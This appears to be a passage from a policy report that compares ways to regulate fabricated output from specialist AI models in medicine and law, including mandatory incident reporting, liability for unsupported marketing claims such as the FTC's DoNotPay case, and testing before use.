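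Charlotin's database already records some invented legal cases, even though suppliers have no duty to report them, because judges write about the ones they find. A mandatory reporting system might also include errors that lawyers catch before filing, but the reports could reveal confidential client work. Investigators could use such reports to tell whether domain adaptation caused an error only if they could put the same question to the base model.

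### Liability for unsupported claims

Under the fourth option, a supplier that says its specialist model fabricates less would have to be able to prove it. States can often enforce this with existing consumer protection law, as Texas did with Pieces. The Federal Trade Commission applied the same principle to legal services in its 2024 complaint against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer". The commission alleged that the company had not tested whether its output matched a human lawyer's, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

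This option places little burden on suppliers that make modest claims, and it does not depend on a particular test. A company that changes its model but keeps its old advertisement risks making a claim that is no longer true. The main weakness is that a supplier can avoid enforcement by saying less. It could replace a stated rate with a phrase such as "trusted by clinicians", which would leave buyers with even less information. Regulators also usually act after customers have relied on the claim, and because Pieces was not fined, its case may not have worried other companies much. A hospital that tunes a model for its own staff may make no advertising claims for regulators to act on.

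### Which option suits each profession

For medicine, the evidence best supports testing a model before use and again after any major change. Fabrications in clinical text are hard for readers to notice and rarely become public, so incident reports and lawsuits would catch too few of them, too late. Clinicians' review is also an imperfect safeguard, since the junior pharmacists in Shanghai accepted a third of the model's false alarms. General models can fabricate too, so the required test should depend on the possible harm, not on whether the model is specialist. When a supplier claims that medical training made its product safer, regulators should ask for a comparison with the base model. A hospital that tunes its own model should meet the same standard for high-risk uses, but it should be tested with shared questions and should not have to make a full submission for each small change.

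In law, the case for mandatory disclosure is stronger than the case for approval before sale. Lawyers can look up a citation before they rely on it, and courts already punish those who don't, so approval would add less protection than it would in medicine. It would also require a new regulator. But suppliers have published too little reliable information for lawyers to know how much checking each product needs. Making suppliers liable for false claims would help keep their disclosures accurate.

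A state could require disclosure by statute, but bar associations could act without one. They could advise that lawyers may check a legal tool's output less than a chatbot's only if the tool's supplier has published results on a common test, or if the lawyer has tested the tool on similar work. This would replace Opinion 512's allowance for tools designed for lawyers with one that depends on evidence.
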